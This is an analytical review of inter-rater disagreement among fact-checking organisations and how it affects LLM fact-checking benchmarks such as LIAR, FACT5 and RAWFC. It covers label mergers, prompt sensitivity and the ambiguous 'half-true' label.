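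Across 109 statements rated by both organisations, the correlation between their ratings was 0.45, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Agreement was nearly perfect for pants on fire and weakened steadily towards half true, where Markowitz and colleagues call the spread of Pinocchios "seemingly random". For example, the Post gave the maximum four Pinocchios to Trump's boast that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it half true because he had once received an award for donating land. The correlation probably understates general agreement, since the sample left out almost all statements at the true end of the scale, but this cannot explain why agreement within the sample was worse for half-truths than for other statements.

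When ratings differed, it was mostly by only one step, and Markowitz and colleagues stress that the organisations almost always agreed on whether a statement was basically true or false. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, just one appeared in the Post's database. Nobody can extend this comparison to new claims, because the Post dropped its Fact Checker after Glenn Kessler left in July 2025 (Ryan 2026, *2026 census*).

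Individual fact-checkers may also have different habits. Lee and colleagues' *Rating preference across authors appendix* (2023) shows that some Snopes writers gave a larger share of middle ratings such as "mixture", while others favoured true or false. But those writers may have covered different subjects. To tell whether habit explains the difference, researchers need several fact-checkers to rate the same items.

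For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers each research the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's software had selected partly because they seemed likely to be false or misleading. The fact-checkers could call an article true, misleading or false, or answer that they couldn't tell. All three gave the same answer for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%. On average, two fact-checkers therefore agreed on about 63% of the articles. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters and corrects for chance, was 0.38.

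The fact-checkers in this test could not skip difficult articles and all had the same options, so neither selection nor mismatched scales can explain their disagreement. They also rated each article's accuracy on several numerical scales, and those ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones. PolitiFact's claims are mostly political, which suggests that they are harder to agree on. But Allen and colleagues recorded individual judgements, and a panel that discusses each claim might be more consistent.

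### From newsroom ratings to benchmark labels

*"Liar, Liar Pants on Fire"* (Wang, 2017) turned PolitiFact's ratings into a standard test for software. It introduced LIAR, a dataset of about 12,800 short statements labelled with PolitiFact's ratings. A program receives a statement, sometimes with details such as the speaker's name and party, and must predict which of six ratings PolitiFact gave it. This let researchers train and compare systems on thousands of professional verdicts without paying anyone to check claims. The dataset treats each rating as the correct answer, although three editors reached it by argument.

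Some of LIAR's half-true labels record a change of position rather than a half-truth. PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter rates whether politicians have changed their positions, and Wang merged its ratings into the main scale. A "full flop" became false, a "half flip" became half-true and "no flip" became true. Adair defines a half flip as a partial change in position and says the rating doesn't indicate whether the change was good or bad. A politician can change position without saying anything inaccurate, so a judge that correctly finds no error in such a statement may still be marked wrong.

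A fixed label can also become outdated. PolitiFact bases its ratings on the information available when the speaker made the statement. A model that searches the web years later may find better evidence and reach a sounder verdict, but score lower because that verdict differs from the original label.

*FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) introduced a newer and much smaller benchmark drawn from several organisations. It contains 150 statements, mostly from 2024, with reference labels on a five-step scale from false to true. PolitiFact supplied 111 of the statements, CNN 15, the *Washington Post* 14 and Snopes 10. Chowdhury and colleagues converted the original verdicts as follows.

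| FACT5 label | PolitiFact | *Washington Post* | Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Geppetto Checkmark | True |
| Mostly true | Mostly true | One Pinocchio | Mostly true |
| Half true | Half true | Two Pinocchios | Mixture |
| Mostly false | Mostly false | Three Pinocchios | Mostly false |
| False | False or pants on fire | Four Pinocchios | False |

The results of Markowitz and colleagues cast doubt on the table's middle row, which matches two Pinocchios with half-true. If PolitiFact's half-truths receive a nearly random number of Pinocchios, neither rating can be reliably translated into the other. The published mapping has no column for CNN, whose fact-checker Daniel Dale told the Reynolds Journalism Institute for *World of trade-offs* that he prefers a custom-written summary to a simple label. Someone therefore had to infer a rating from each CNN article.

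The damage to FACT5's half-true category is limited, because 22 of its 27 statements come from PolitiFact and only 5 needed translation. The category therefore mostly reflects PolitiFact's judgement, despite the range of sources. Chowdhury and colleagues map Snopes's "unproven", which covers missing evidence, to a separate label, "unverifiable". Models may use this label, but it is not the reference label for any of the 150 statements. Chowdhury and colleagues also exclude unverifiable verdicts from their distance-based scores, because these verdicts have no place on the scale from false to true.

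One of the two systems that Chowdhury and colleagues tested had particular trouble recognising half-truths. It used the small open model Mistral-7B to split each statement into claims, search the web and return a verdict. The system tried each statement three times, and the researchers kept the attempt closest to the reference label. Even with this generous rule, it matched only 22% of the half-true statements, rating 40% as mostly true and 33% as mostly false. These errors resemble the disagreement among human fact-checkers, but they could have many causes. The model is weak, the test included just 27 half-true and 27 true statements, and the system also matched only 22% of the true ones.

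Reference labels can be faulty even without a middle option. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks in which a judge must decide whether a document supports a statement. Four language models checked every item. Human annotators then examined the 344 items where a model disagreed with the reference label and its reasoning passed three further automatic checks. They found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, together about 16% of the collection.

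Journalists would recognize many of the ambiguities. If a document says 1000.3 and a statement says 1000, it is unclear whether the document supports the statement. Other ambiguities depended on background knowledge, such as whether "Red Devils" and "United" refer to the same football club. In the first round of inspection, two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the items.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth out of nine. It had led OpenAI's o1 by 73.4 to 72.7 on macro F1 (out of 100), but trailed it by 81.2 to 85.4 on the cleaned set. Random labelling mistakes would mostly shrink the gaps between models without reordering them, so the change of order suggests that the faulty items raised some models' scores relative to others. MiniCheck also scored highest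 against the original labels of the ambiguous items, perhaps because it follows the benchmarks' labelling patterns more closely than the larger models.

The audit could not find wrong labels that all four language models accepted, because annotators saw an item only if at least one model disagreed with its label. This may have biased the cleaned set in favor of large language models in general, although Seo and colleagues excluded the four screening models from the ranking. Before the audit, they had also discarded about 42% of the original items because another model judged the statements ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the 16% applies only to items that had passed this first round of cleaning. Benchmarks with five or six labels probably have more doubtful items, since annotators must also decide how misleading a claim is.

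### The ceiling on a model's score

When fact-checkers disagree, no judge can match all of them. Data from Allen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the highest possible score. Suppose a judge always gave the most common answer among the three fact-checkers, and a researcher scored it against one of the three at random. It would be right every time when all three agreed, two times in three when only two agreed, and one time in three when all differed. Its score would be 49.3% + 28.0% + 2.9%, or about 80%, the most any judge could achieve on those articles. This estimate is probably a little too high, because with only three fact-checkers the most common answer depends partly on chance.

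A fourth fact-checker of similar skill would probably score about 63%, the rate at which any two of the original three agreed. A model could therefore beat a typical professional on such a test by better predicting the usual answer, without knowing more about any article. Fact-checking organisations agree with each other at a similar rate, with exact agreement of 64% in Lim's sample and 70% in Lee and colleagues' sample. A model that matches two-thirds of PolitiFact's five-step ratings may already agree with PolitiFact about as often as another fact-checking organisation would.

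For years this ceiling hardly mattered, because Wang's best system matched only about 27% of LIAR's six-way labels, well below the limit set by human disagreement. With stronger models, a gain from 65% to 75% could mean better fact-checking or closer imitation of PolitiFact's editors, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

However, agreement between organisations doesn't set a hard limit on how well a model can score on benchmarks that use only PolitiFact's ratings. A model can learn PolitiFact's habits, or its training data may have included the published rating. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that blocking PolitiFact's website during a search doesn't fully keep its findings from the model, since other pages repeat them. The actual limit depends on how often PolitiFact would give the same claim the same rating twice, which none of these researchers tested by having two of its panels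 rate a claim independently.

The ceiling on agreement is also lower for half-true than for the scale as a whole. Lim found the weakest agreement there or close to it, as did Markowitz and colleagues. If another organisation would give half-true to only half of the claims PolitiFact rates half-true, a judge exactly as good as that organisation would miss the other half. Most of its misses would be one step away, at mostly true or mostly false.

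## The same claims under different label sets and prompts

Disagreement among fact-checkers limits how well any judge can score, but a judge's score also depends on the labels and instructions it receives. To measure that effect, researchers have to keep the claims fixed and change only the label set or the prompt. Sahitaj and colleagues did this by giving the same models the same 17,856 PolitiFact claims with two, three and five labels.

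### Two, three and five labels

The claims date from 2007 to January 2024. Sahitaj and colleagues left out social media posts because PolitiFact had rated most of them false. They also treated "pants on fire" as false, which left five labels. For the three-label test, they merged true with mostly true and false with mostly false. For the two-label test, they also grouped half-true with true and mostly true.

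Four open models from the Llama 3 family, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, judged the claims. The prompt gave the speaker, the context, the claim and one worked example per label. In half of the tests, it also included the top ten results of a web search that excluded well-known fact-checking sites. Each model wrote an analysis, a verdict and an explanation. The final verdict was the majority verdict from three runs.

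Llama 3.3 70B with web evidence did best under all three label sets:

| Label set | Reported macro F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 0.747 | 73.4% | 50.1% | 0.47 |
| Three labels | 0.550 | 58.9% | 37.1% | 0.35 |
| Five labels | 0.351 | 40.5% | 21.3% | 0.24 |

Adding labels would lower raw accuracy even if the model were equally skilled at every task, because guesses would be right less often. The guessing column gives the baselines that Sahitaj and colleagues report, which match the accuracy of drawing labels at random in the proportions PolitiFact uses. The last column corrects for guessing in the same way as Cohen's kappa, which for two labels gives (0.734 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.47.

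The corrected score still falls by almost half between two labels and five, so the loss of lucky guesses explains only part of the drop. It also falls when measured against a tougher baseline, a program that always chooses the most common label. That program would score 52.7%, 47.3% and 29.3%, which gives corrected scores of 0.44, 0.22 and 0.16.

Adding labels could lower accuracy this much without changing the model's assessment of any claim. Suppose that Llama and PolitiFact each place every claim on a single scale and then cut the scale into labels, as in the hidden-score model described earlier. Suppose also that both sets of scores are normally distributed and that Llama uses each label as often as PolitiFact does. If the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.67, Llama will match 73.4% of the two-way labels. With the same scores, it will match about 60% of the three-way labels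 and 40% of the five-way labels, close to the actual figures of 58.9% and 40.5%.

The same calculation suggests why half-true is hard to match. In the three-label test, the model would match about 72% of the false claims and 63% of the true ones, but only 27% of the half-true ones. Half-true covers a narrow part of the scale between the other two labels, so a small error in either direction gives the wrong verdict. A judge could therefore do badly on half-truths even if it could identify partial truth and omission well. Sahitaj and colleagues don't publish results for individual labels, so these percentages are untested predictions.

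ModernBERT, a small text classifier, showed a similar decline when Sahitaj and colleagues trained it on PolitiFact's ratings, once for each label set. In an earlier version of their paper, its accuracy with web evidence was 71.8% with two labels, 55.9% with three and 39.2% with five. Unlike Llama, ModernBERT had thousands of examples from which to learn where PolitiFact draws the lines between ratings. Its accuracy still fell about as steeply, so Llama's decline probably has little to do with unfamiliarity with PolitiFact's scale. The finer distinctions are hard to predict from a claim and ten search results.

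The smaller Llama models don't fit this account. Without evidence, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.4% with two labels, 46.4% with three and 27.3% with five. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 0.01, 0.15 and 0.08, so its corrected score rose when half-true became available. The 8-billion-parameter model also had its best corrected score with three labels, with or without evidence. These results are weak evidence that a middle label helps small models, because always answering "mostly false" in the three-label test would have scored 47.3%, slightly more than either small model scored without evidence. Their poor performance with two labels still needs explaining.

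Web evidence raised the best model's accuracy under every label set, by 2.7 percentage points with two labels, 3.3 with three and 4.8 with five. One would expect this if search results often supply the detail that separates one rating from the next. For example, a model's training data may include the fact that the mayor's hospital hired 100 nurses but not how many left, which a news article could supply.

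### An error in the two-label scores

Sahitaj and colleagues do not explain a discrepancy in their two-label results. They report both micro and macro F1. Micro F1 pools the verdicts for all labels before calculating a single score, and it must equal accuracy when every claim has one reference label and receives one verdict. Each wrong verdict counts once against the label the judge chose and once against the label it missed, so with C correct verdicts and W wrong ones, micro F1 is 2C / (2C + 2W), which simplifies to accuracy, C / (C + W).

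Micro F1 and accuracy are identical throughout the three-label and five-label results, but they differ for every model in the two-label results. There, the best model has a micro F1 of 0.747 and an accuracy of 0.734, while the smallest model without evidence has a micro F1 of 0.624 and an accuracy of 0.504.

If the accuracy figures are right, the macro F1 figures must also be wrong. With two labels, macro F1 can't be higher than accuracy. For a fixed number of errors, it is highest when the correct verdicts are split evenly between the labels, and it then equals accuracy. Yet the reported macro F1 is higher than accuracy in all eight tests.

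The two-label F1 figures may describe "mostly true" alone instead of an average over both labels. That would explain why macro F1, micro F1 and weighted F1 are identical for every model. It is also arithmetically possible in all eight tests, given that 52.7% of the claims count as true. If so, the best model's real macro F1 was about 0.73, and the fall from two labels to three is nearly as large as reported. Without evidence, the smallest model would have answered "mostly true" to about 79% of the claims, and its real macro F1 would be about 0.45 instead of 0.624. This would also account for its near-chance accuracy with two labels.

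The earlier version of the paper has a similar problem in its ModernBERT results. Macro F1 equals accuracy in every test and micro F1 is lower, as if the two F1 columns had been swapped. Accuracy is therefore the safer basis for comparing label sets.

### Where the half-true claims go

The two-label test also depends on how researchers choose to treat half-true claims. Sahitaj and colleagues count these claims, about a fifth of the total, as true. Other researchers count mixed verdicts as false, and a third option is to drop them.

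| Treatment of half-true | Claims that count as true | Claims that count as false | Score for always answering "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as true | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| Count as false | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Drop | 41% | 59% | 59% |

A program that ignores the claims can gain 20 points from this choice. A real judge's score can also change while its verdicts stay the same. For example, a judge that is right about 85% of the clearly true and clearly false claims and answers "true" to 70% of the half-truths would score 82% if half-true counts as true, 74% if it counts as false, and 85% if the researcher drops the half-truths. A second judge that does equally well on the clear claims but answers "true" to only 30% of the half-truths would score 74% if half-true counts as true and 82% if it counts as false. Which judge scores higher therefore depends on whether the researcher counts half-true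 as true or as false.

Both judges may be right about the facts. Suppose the mayor says that the hospital hired 100 nurses and waiting times fell, and only the part about nurses is accurate. A judge with two labels has to decide whether one error makes the whole statement false. In Sahitaj and colleagues' scheme, the correct label for a typical half-truth like this is "mostly true". But they kept PolitiFact's definitions when they merged the labels, and PolitiFact defines "mostly true" as accurate but in need of clarification. A judge that followed this definition closely could reasonably reject the mayor's statement and be marked wrong.

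The definitions create a similar difficulty at the false end of the scale. "Mostly false" describes a claim that contains an element of truth, but in the two-label and three-label tests it was also the correct answer for claims with no truth in them. This is less likely to mislead a judge, since no other available label fits those claims better.

Merging labels can also make useful information look useless. When Sahitaj and colleagues gave ModernBERT the setting of each claim, such as a speech or an interview, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 33.8% with five labels but fell from 66.6% to 63.6% with two. They suggest that merging put claims from dissimilar settings under the same label, which turned the setting into noise. The three-point drop might also be due to chance variation in training, since they didn't train the classifier repeatedly to measure it.

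### Rewording the prompt

Even with a fixed label set, two descriptions of the task that look equivalent can produce different verdicts. Liu (2026) tested this in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* on 1,200 PolitiFact claims, 200 for each of the six ratings. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, judged every claim under 20 versions of the instructions, ten formal and ten conversational. Every version offered "no verdict" as a seventh option.

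When the wording of the prompt changed, the same model gave the same label to between 46% and 71% of the claims, depending on which two versions were compared. Two fact-checking organisations agree about as often, on 64% to 70% of the claims they both check, when researchers require exact matches.

Liu nonetheless describes the PolitiFact verdicts as stable, because the agreement rates varied less between pairs of prompts (a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06) than on a test of sorting questions by type. But a small spread means only that most pairs of prompts disagreed at similar rates. If every pair agreed on half of the claims, the standard deviation would be zero, yet rewording the prompt would still change half of the verdicts. On the question-sorting test, GPT-4o mini's average agreement was 71%, equal to the highest figure for any pair of prompts on PolitiFact claims.

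Liu's scoring of near misses doesn't settle the matter either. When a verdict one step from PolitiFact's rating received most of the credit, GPT-4o mini scored 0.76 out of 1 and Llama 0.71, with hardly any variation between prompts. But if the six ratings are evenly spaced, a judge that always answered half-true without reading the claims would score 0.70 on this balanced set, almost as high as Llama. A judge can therefore get a good and steady score under this method by staying near the middle of the scale.

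Liu doesn't report which labels replaced which. The changes may have been mostly between neighbouring labels, such as half-true and mostly false, or they may have included moves to "no verdict", which isn't on the scale. Readers can still conclude that something is wrong with a claim if its verdict switches between half-true and mostly false, but a switch between half-true and "no verdict" leaves it unclear whether the model found a flaw at all.

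Some of the changes may be reasonable responses to changed instructions. In the standard prompt, a half-true statement "leaves out important details or takes things out of context", as on PolitiFact's own scale. In one conversational version, it "has some truth but leaves out key details", with no mention of context. A genuine quotation that a politician has taken out of context fits the standard definition better than the conversational one. The definition of "pants on fire" also changes, from a ridiculous claim to a "completely false and very misleading" one. Because these prompts vary the meaning of the labels as well as the style of the request, comparing them can't isolate the effect of style.

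Random variation is another possible cause. Liu set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in their output, to zero, but a model can still give different answers to an identical prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, found that GPT-4o mini, also at zero temperature, repeated its own score 87% to 94% of the time on four tests of scoring text from 1 to 5. If it is about as consistent on PolitiFact claims, random variation explains only a minority of the changes that Liu found. Political claims with seven options may produce more variation, however, and running each prompt again would have shown how much.

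Switching the symbols for the options can change a model's verdicts more than rephrasing the instructions. *Safety-Flag* (2026) describes a test of content moderation, where a model decides whether to flag a piece of text. On a set of ethics questions, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut the share of acceptable items that the small model Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged from 26% to 4%, but raised the share of bad items it missed from 6% to 46%. Rephrasing the policy left its error rates almost unchanged. Although the test wasn't of fact-checking, it suggests that a judge with only two labels can also be sensitive to how they are presented, so removing half-true from the list would not by itself make verdicts stable.

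Researchers sometimes adjust prompts separately for each model. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a multilingual test with the options true, false and "no verdict", the researchers revised the instructions by hand until each model returned labels in the right format. The Llama models also received an opening line that described them as having "pretraining knowledge about the world". Differences between models, such as how often each declines to judge, may therefore come partly from their instructions.

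A common remedy is to ask the same question in several ways and take the most frequent answer. On the question-sorting test, Liu found that majority votes over ten prompts raised GPT-4o mini's average agreement from 71% to 95%. Liu doesn't report the same calculation for PolitiFact claims, where both models matched only about 30% of PolitiFact's ratings. Voting would probably make those verdicts more repeatable too, but it can't correct an error that most of the prompts share.

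### Do judges avoid the ends of the scale?

A judge might also tend to choose the middle of a scale, regardless of the wording. It would then rate some true and some false claims as half-true, even when the evidence was clear. Psychologists call this central tendency in human raters. The most detailed recent evidence of it in language models comes from medicine.

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, asked models to score 597 drawings of clocks, which doctors use to screen older people for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0 for a drawing nobody could recognise as a clock to 5 for an accurate one, and there were about 100 drawings for each score. GPT-5 often scored the worst and best drawings one point closer to the middle of the scale than human raters did. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100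 that they had scored 5. Its scores were within one point of the human score 92% of the time, so counting near misses as correct would have hidden this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly.

Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, so any inaccurate rater will seem to favour the middle somewhat. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image classifier they had trained on thousands of scored drawings. GPT-5 made errors towards the middle on 34.0% of the drawings and the classifier on 25.6%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the raw counts for GPT-5 suggest.

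The two ends of the scale also seem to involve different problems. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only 2 of those that deserved a 1. It could evidently tell the two groups apart but reserved 0 for the very worst cases, which is consistent with reluctance to use an extreme score. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. These figures suggest that GPT-5 could not tell those two groups apart, because a model that was merely too strict would still give more 5s to the better drawings. Zhang and colleagues instead take the figures as evidence of a scoring habit, because the model was clearly able to award a 5.

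With 30 scored examples, five for each score, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on the best drawings and from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing the medical language from the prompt did not help, and accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%, so caution about medical judgments is unlikely to explain its low accuracy.

Language models show different preferences in other rating tasks. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score written answers from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5, while GPT-4o and a small Mistral model favoured 4. These results fit better with each model having its own preferred score, sometimes the highest, than with the claim Zhang and colleagues cite the study to support, that language models avoid extreme scores. Changing the order of the score descriptions, or replacing the numbers with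 letters or Roman numerals, altered about 16% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores and up to 46% of those from the small model Qwen3-8B, but the models' overall preferences mostly stayed the same.

The meaning of the midpoint also matters. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten models rate how positive or how toxic a sentence was on four numerical scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. With all ratings converted to the 1-to-7 scale, changing the scale moved sentiment ratings by only 0.06 points on average. Toxicity ratings moved by 0.19 points on average and by 0.93 at most.

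Most of the effect on toxicity came from the scale with zero in the middle, where models rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models treat zero as "neutral". A judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 to mean that nothing is wrong with it has placed it halfway to the most toxic score. Longer prompts that explained each score reduced the error. This pull towards the middle comes from misinterpreting the middle score. Something similar could happen with "mixed" or "half-true" if a judge used the label to mean "no opinion".

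Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested correct-or-incorrect verdicts on 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the right answers supplied to the judge. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely changed with the prompt, but the types of error did change. Wrong answers that the judge had accepted made up 81% of the mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. A judge can therefore be equally accurate under two prompts but much more lenient under one of them. The effect may differ for fact-checking, where the judge has no answer key.

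Numbers can carry associations. Kim and colleagues reversed a scale so that 1, not 5, meant excellent, then converted the scores back. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and test, agreement between the two directions was more than 2 percentage points lower than agreement between two identical runs. Of the summary-scoring tasks, checking a summary against its source is the closest to fact-checking. Reversing the scale affected scores on this task the least for six of the seven judges, but the most for GPT-5.4. This method can't detect a preference for the midpoint, because a 3 on a five-point scale remains a 3 after reversal.

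These rating studies all concern other tasks, and neither Sahitaj and colleagues nor Liu shows a tendency to choose the middle label in verdicts about truth. Low accuracy with a middle label could result from such a tendency, but also from a judge that errs equally in both directions or calls too many claims false. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how often the judge used each label and which claims received it.

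One set of scores for political claims does suggest a lopsided pattern. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a check of its method on 2,159 claims rated by PolitiFact, in which GPT-5.4 scored how misleading each claim was from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.37 for true claims, 0.55 for mostly true, 0.77 for mostly false and 0.90 for false. True claims were therefore 0.37 from their end of the scale on average, compared with 0.10 for false claims. A general preference for the middle should affect both ends, so suspicion of true claims fits these averages better.

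Even that reading is uncertain. The set contained only 67 true claims, and a true claim can still mislead, as the boast about 100 new nurses does. GPT-5.4 could also have averaged 0.37 by scoring nearly every true claim around 0.37, which would look like hedging, or by scoring about a third of them near 1 and the rest near 0, which would mean a series of confident mistakes. Genuine doubt would also raise the average, since a judge that reports being 80% sure a claim is sound will score it above 0.

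The experiment by Sahitaj and colleagues could provide a better test, because the same models judged the same claims with and without the half-true label. A researcher with the individual verdicts could count how many clearly true and clearly false claims moved to half-true when that label was added, and compare this with how many verdicts changed between the three repeated runs. If far more clear claims moved than the single-scale calculation predicts, that would be evidence that the models' judgments of truth are pulled towards the middle.

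## RAWFC: one label for partial truth and for missing evidence

A count of a judge's half-true verdicts doesn't show what each verdict means, and the reference label can be just as ambiguous. The RAWFC benchmark labels claims as true, false or half-true. Its half-true label covers claims that fact-checkers found partly accurate and claims they could not settle. A judge can therefore match the label without identifying any partial truth.

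### Building the two datasets

Yang, Ma and colleagues built RAWFC and a companion dataset, LIAR-RAW, for *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection* (2022). They wanted to test whether software can judge a claim from ordinary web coverage before any fact-checker has published a verdict. For RAWFC, they collected claims and ratings from Snopes, searched the web for each claim's keywords and kept up to 30 pages per claim. They removed pages from fact-checking sites and pages published after the Snopes article. They reduced Snopes's ratings to three labels.

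| RAWFC label | Original Snopes ratings | All claims | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True, mostly true, correct attribution | 695 | 67 |
| Half-true | Mixture, unproven | 671 | 67 |
| False | False, mostly false, misattributed | 646 | 66 |

Snopes uses "mixture" for claims with both accurate and inaccurate parts, and "unproven" for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Yang and colleagues mention merging the two ratings into "half-true" in one line of an appendix and give no reason for it. They also don't report how many of the 671 half-true claims had each rating.

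Other researchers, such as Chowdhury and colleagues in FACT5, keep these ratings separate. *CAAFC* (2026), which describes a system for checking and correcting claims, counts partially true and misleading claims as false and has a separate "unverifiable" verdict. A half-right claim would be half-true in RAWFC but false in CAAFC.

LIAR-RAW adds web reports to 12,590 PolitiFact claims from the LIAR dataset and keeps all six ratings: 1,013 pants on fire, 2,466 false, 2,057 barely true (PolitiFact's earlier name for mostly false), 2,594 half-true, 2,439 mostly true and 2,021 true. PolitiFact has no rating for missing evidence, so half-true should mean here that a claim is flawed, except where LIAR used the label for a change of position. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), which tests how systems cope with planted evidence, calls RAWFC and LIAR-RAW standard benchmarks.

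A judge on RAWFC may also lack evidence that Snopes had, and the labels don't record this. Snopes's writers can interview people and find documents, while the judge may see only earlier web coverage. If Snopes confirmed a claim by phoning a witness whom no earlier report had quoted, the reference label is true, even though the reports can't settle the claim. A judge that answers half-true because the evidence is missing is then marked wrong, but the same answer is marked correct when Snopes couldn't find the evidence either.

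### What the judges are told

The systems tested on RAWFC don't share a definition of half-true. *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* (Zhang and Gao, 2023) introduced HiSS, in which GPT-3.5 splits a claim into smaller ones and writes questions about each. HiSS searches the web for the questions that the model marks as ones it can't answer confidently. The prompt lists the labels without defining them, so the model has to infer their meaning from four worked examples.

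Zhang and Gao publish the examples they used for PolitiFact's scale. The half-true one is Bernie Sanders's statement that 85 million Americans had no health insurance, a figure that included people with inadequate insurance. Another example, a claim that a military legal office had charged Nancy Pelosi with treason, is rated pants on fire after the search finds no evidence for it and a spokesperson denies it. The examples use half-true for omission, never for missing evidence.

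*Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced L-Defense, a system that explicitly defines a half-true claim as one with both true and false aspects. The system scores every sentence in the reports by how strongly it suggests that the claim is true or false. An LLM then writes a case for each side from the top ten sentences, and a smaller trained model reads both cases and chooses the verdict. When the verdict is half-true, the user sees both cases, under "What's true" and "What's false".

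The scoring step doesn't fully match this definition. During training, the target for a half-true claim is 0.5 for true and 0.5 for false. Suppose the system gives ten sentences equal weight. If five point entirely to true and five point entirely to false, the average is 0.5 for each side. The average is the same if all ten are irrelevant and each scores 0.5 for both. An unproven claim with no useful coverage can therefore match the target as closely as a claim that is half right.

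An example from Wang and colleagues shows that a correct half-true verdict can have little to do with the reasons given for it. The claim blamed the Obama administration for the shortage of N95 masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Snopes, the national stockpile had run down in 2009 and stayed low, but the Trump administration had also ignored signs of a coming shortage. L-Defense correctly answered half-true, but its case for "false" was that the reports gave no concrete evidence of what the Obama administration had done to cause the shortage. GPT-3.5, working from the full set of reports, noted that they did not blame Obama's administration alone and that the later administration had failed to restock. That is close to Snopes's reasoning, but GPT-3.5 answered false and was marked wrong.

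In another example, L-Defense treated missing evidence as a reason to answer false. The claim was that a Harvard study had proved Apple slows down old iPhones to sell new ones. Snopes had found that some updates did slow phones with worn batteries, though Apple said this was to prevent shutdowns. L-Defense found nothing relevant in the reports and rejected the claim.

In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) train a small model to give a verdict and an explanation, then adjust the model's internal activity using cases in which the training had changed its verdict. Their prompt defines half-true as the verdict for a claim that is partially true, or for "insufficient knowledge leading to uncertainty". When the prompt includes evidence, half-true also applies if "the evidence can not prove the claim". Read literally, this wording also covers every false claim, since evidence that refutes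 a claim can't prove it.

Kong and colleagues credit the prompt's template to a paper on commonsense questions and a survey of reasoning in language models, but cite no source for the label definitions. The definitions most likely come from RAWFC, because "partially true or not known" fairly describes "mixture or unproven". Jing Ma is also an author of the RAWFC, L-Defense and REFLEX papers. This evidence is circumstantial, and L-Defense defines the label more narrowly despite the shared author.

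The definition is too broad even as a description of RAWFC's merger. "Unproven" means that Snopes could not find enough evidence, whereas "insufficient knowledge" refers to what the model knows. Under the prompt, a model that has never encountered a well-documented fact should answer half-true, which is wrong according to RAWFC's labels. Kong and colleagues also use the definition for LIAR-RAW, where it fits the PolitiFact ratings even less well.

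The wording may have little effect on REFLEX after training, since the model trains on 537 half-true examples from RAWFC and can learn from them when the label applies. It matters more for a model that receives only the prompt. Kong and colleagues don't test the same model with a narrower definition, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Ten claims, two judges, one score

Two hypothetical judges check ten claims labelled by RAWFC's rules. The informed judge researches each claim thoroughly but rejects any that lacks proof. The uninformed judge answers half-true whenever it finds no evidence.

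| Claims | Snopes rating | RAWFC label | Informed judge | Uninformed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | True | True | True | True |
| 3 | True | True | Half-true (objects to a rounded figure) | Half-true (finds nothing) |
| 4, 5, 6 | False | False | False | False |
| 7, 8 | Mixture | Half-true | Half-true (finds the accurate and inaccurate parts) | Half-true (finds nothing) |
| 9 | Mixture | Half-true | Half-true (finds both parts) | False (finds only the inaccurate part) |
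| 10 | Unproven | Half-true | False (nobody has proved it) | Half-true (finds nothing) |

Each judge answers half-true four times and is right three times, and the reference label is half-true for four claims, so each judge's F1 score for half-true is 6/8, or 0.75. The judges also have the same accuracy (80%), macro F1 and confusion matrix. Yet the informed judge recognised partial truth in all three mixtures and the uninformed judge in none.

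The uninformed judge's "half-true" verdicts on claims 7 and 8 may lead readers to think it found errors, when it found nothing. If "unproven" were a separate label and the uninformed judge used it whenever it found nothing, its accuracy would fall to 60%, while the informed judge would still score 80%.

The merger could favour either kind of judge, depending on the mix of claims. Suppose 50 of the 67 half-true claims in RAWFC's test set were mixtures and 17 were unproven. A judge that recognised every mixture but called every unproven claim false would match 50 of the labels, while one that recognised every unproven claim but called every mixture false would match 17. Reversing the proportions would reverse the scores. Without a breakdown of the 671 claims, readers can't tell which ability counts for more in the benchmark.

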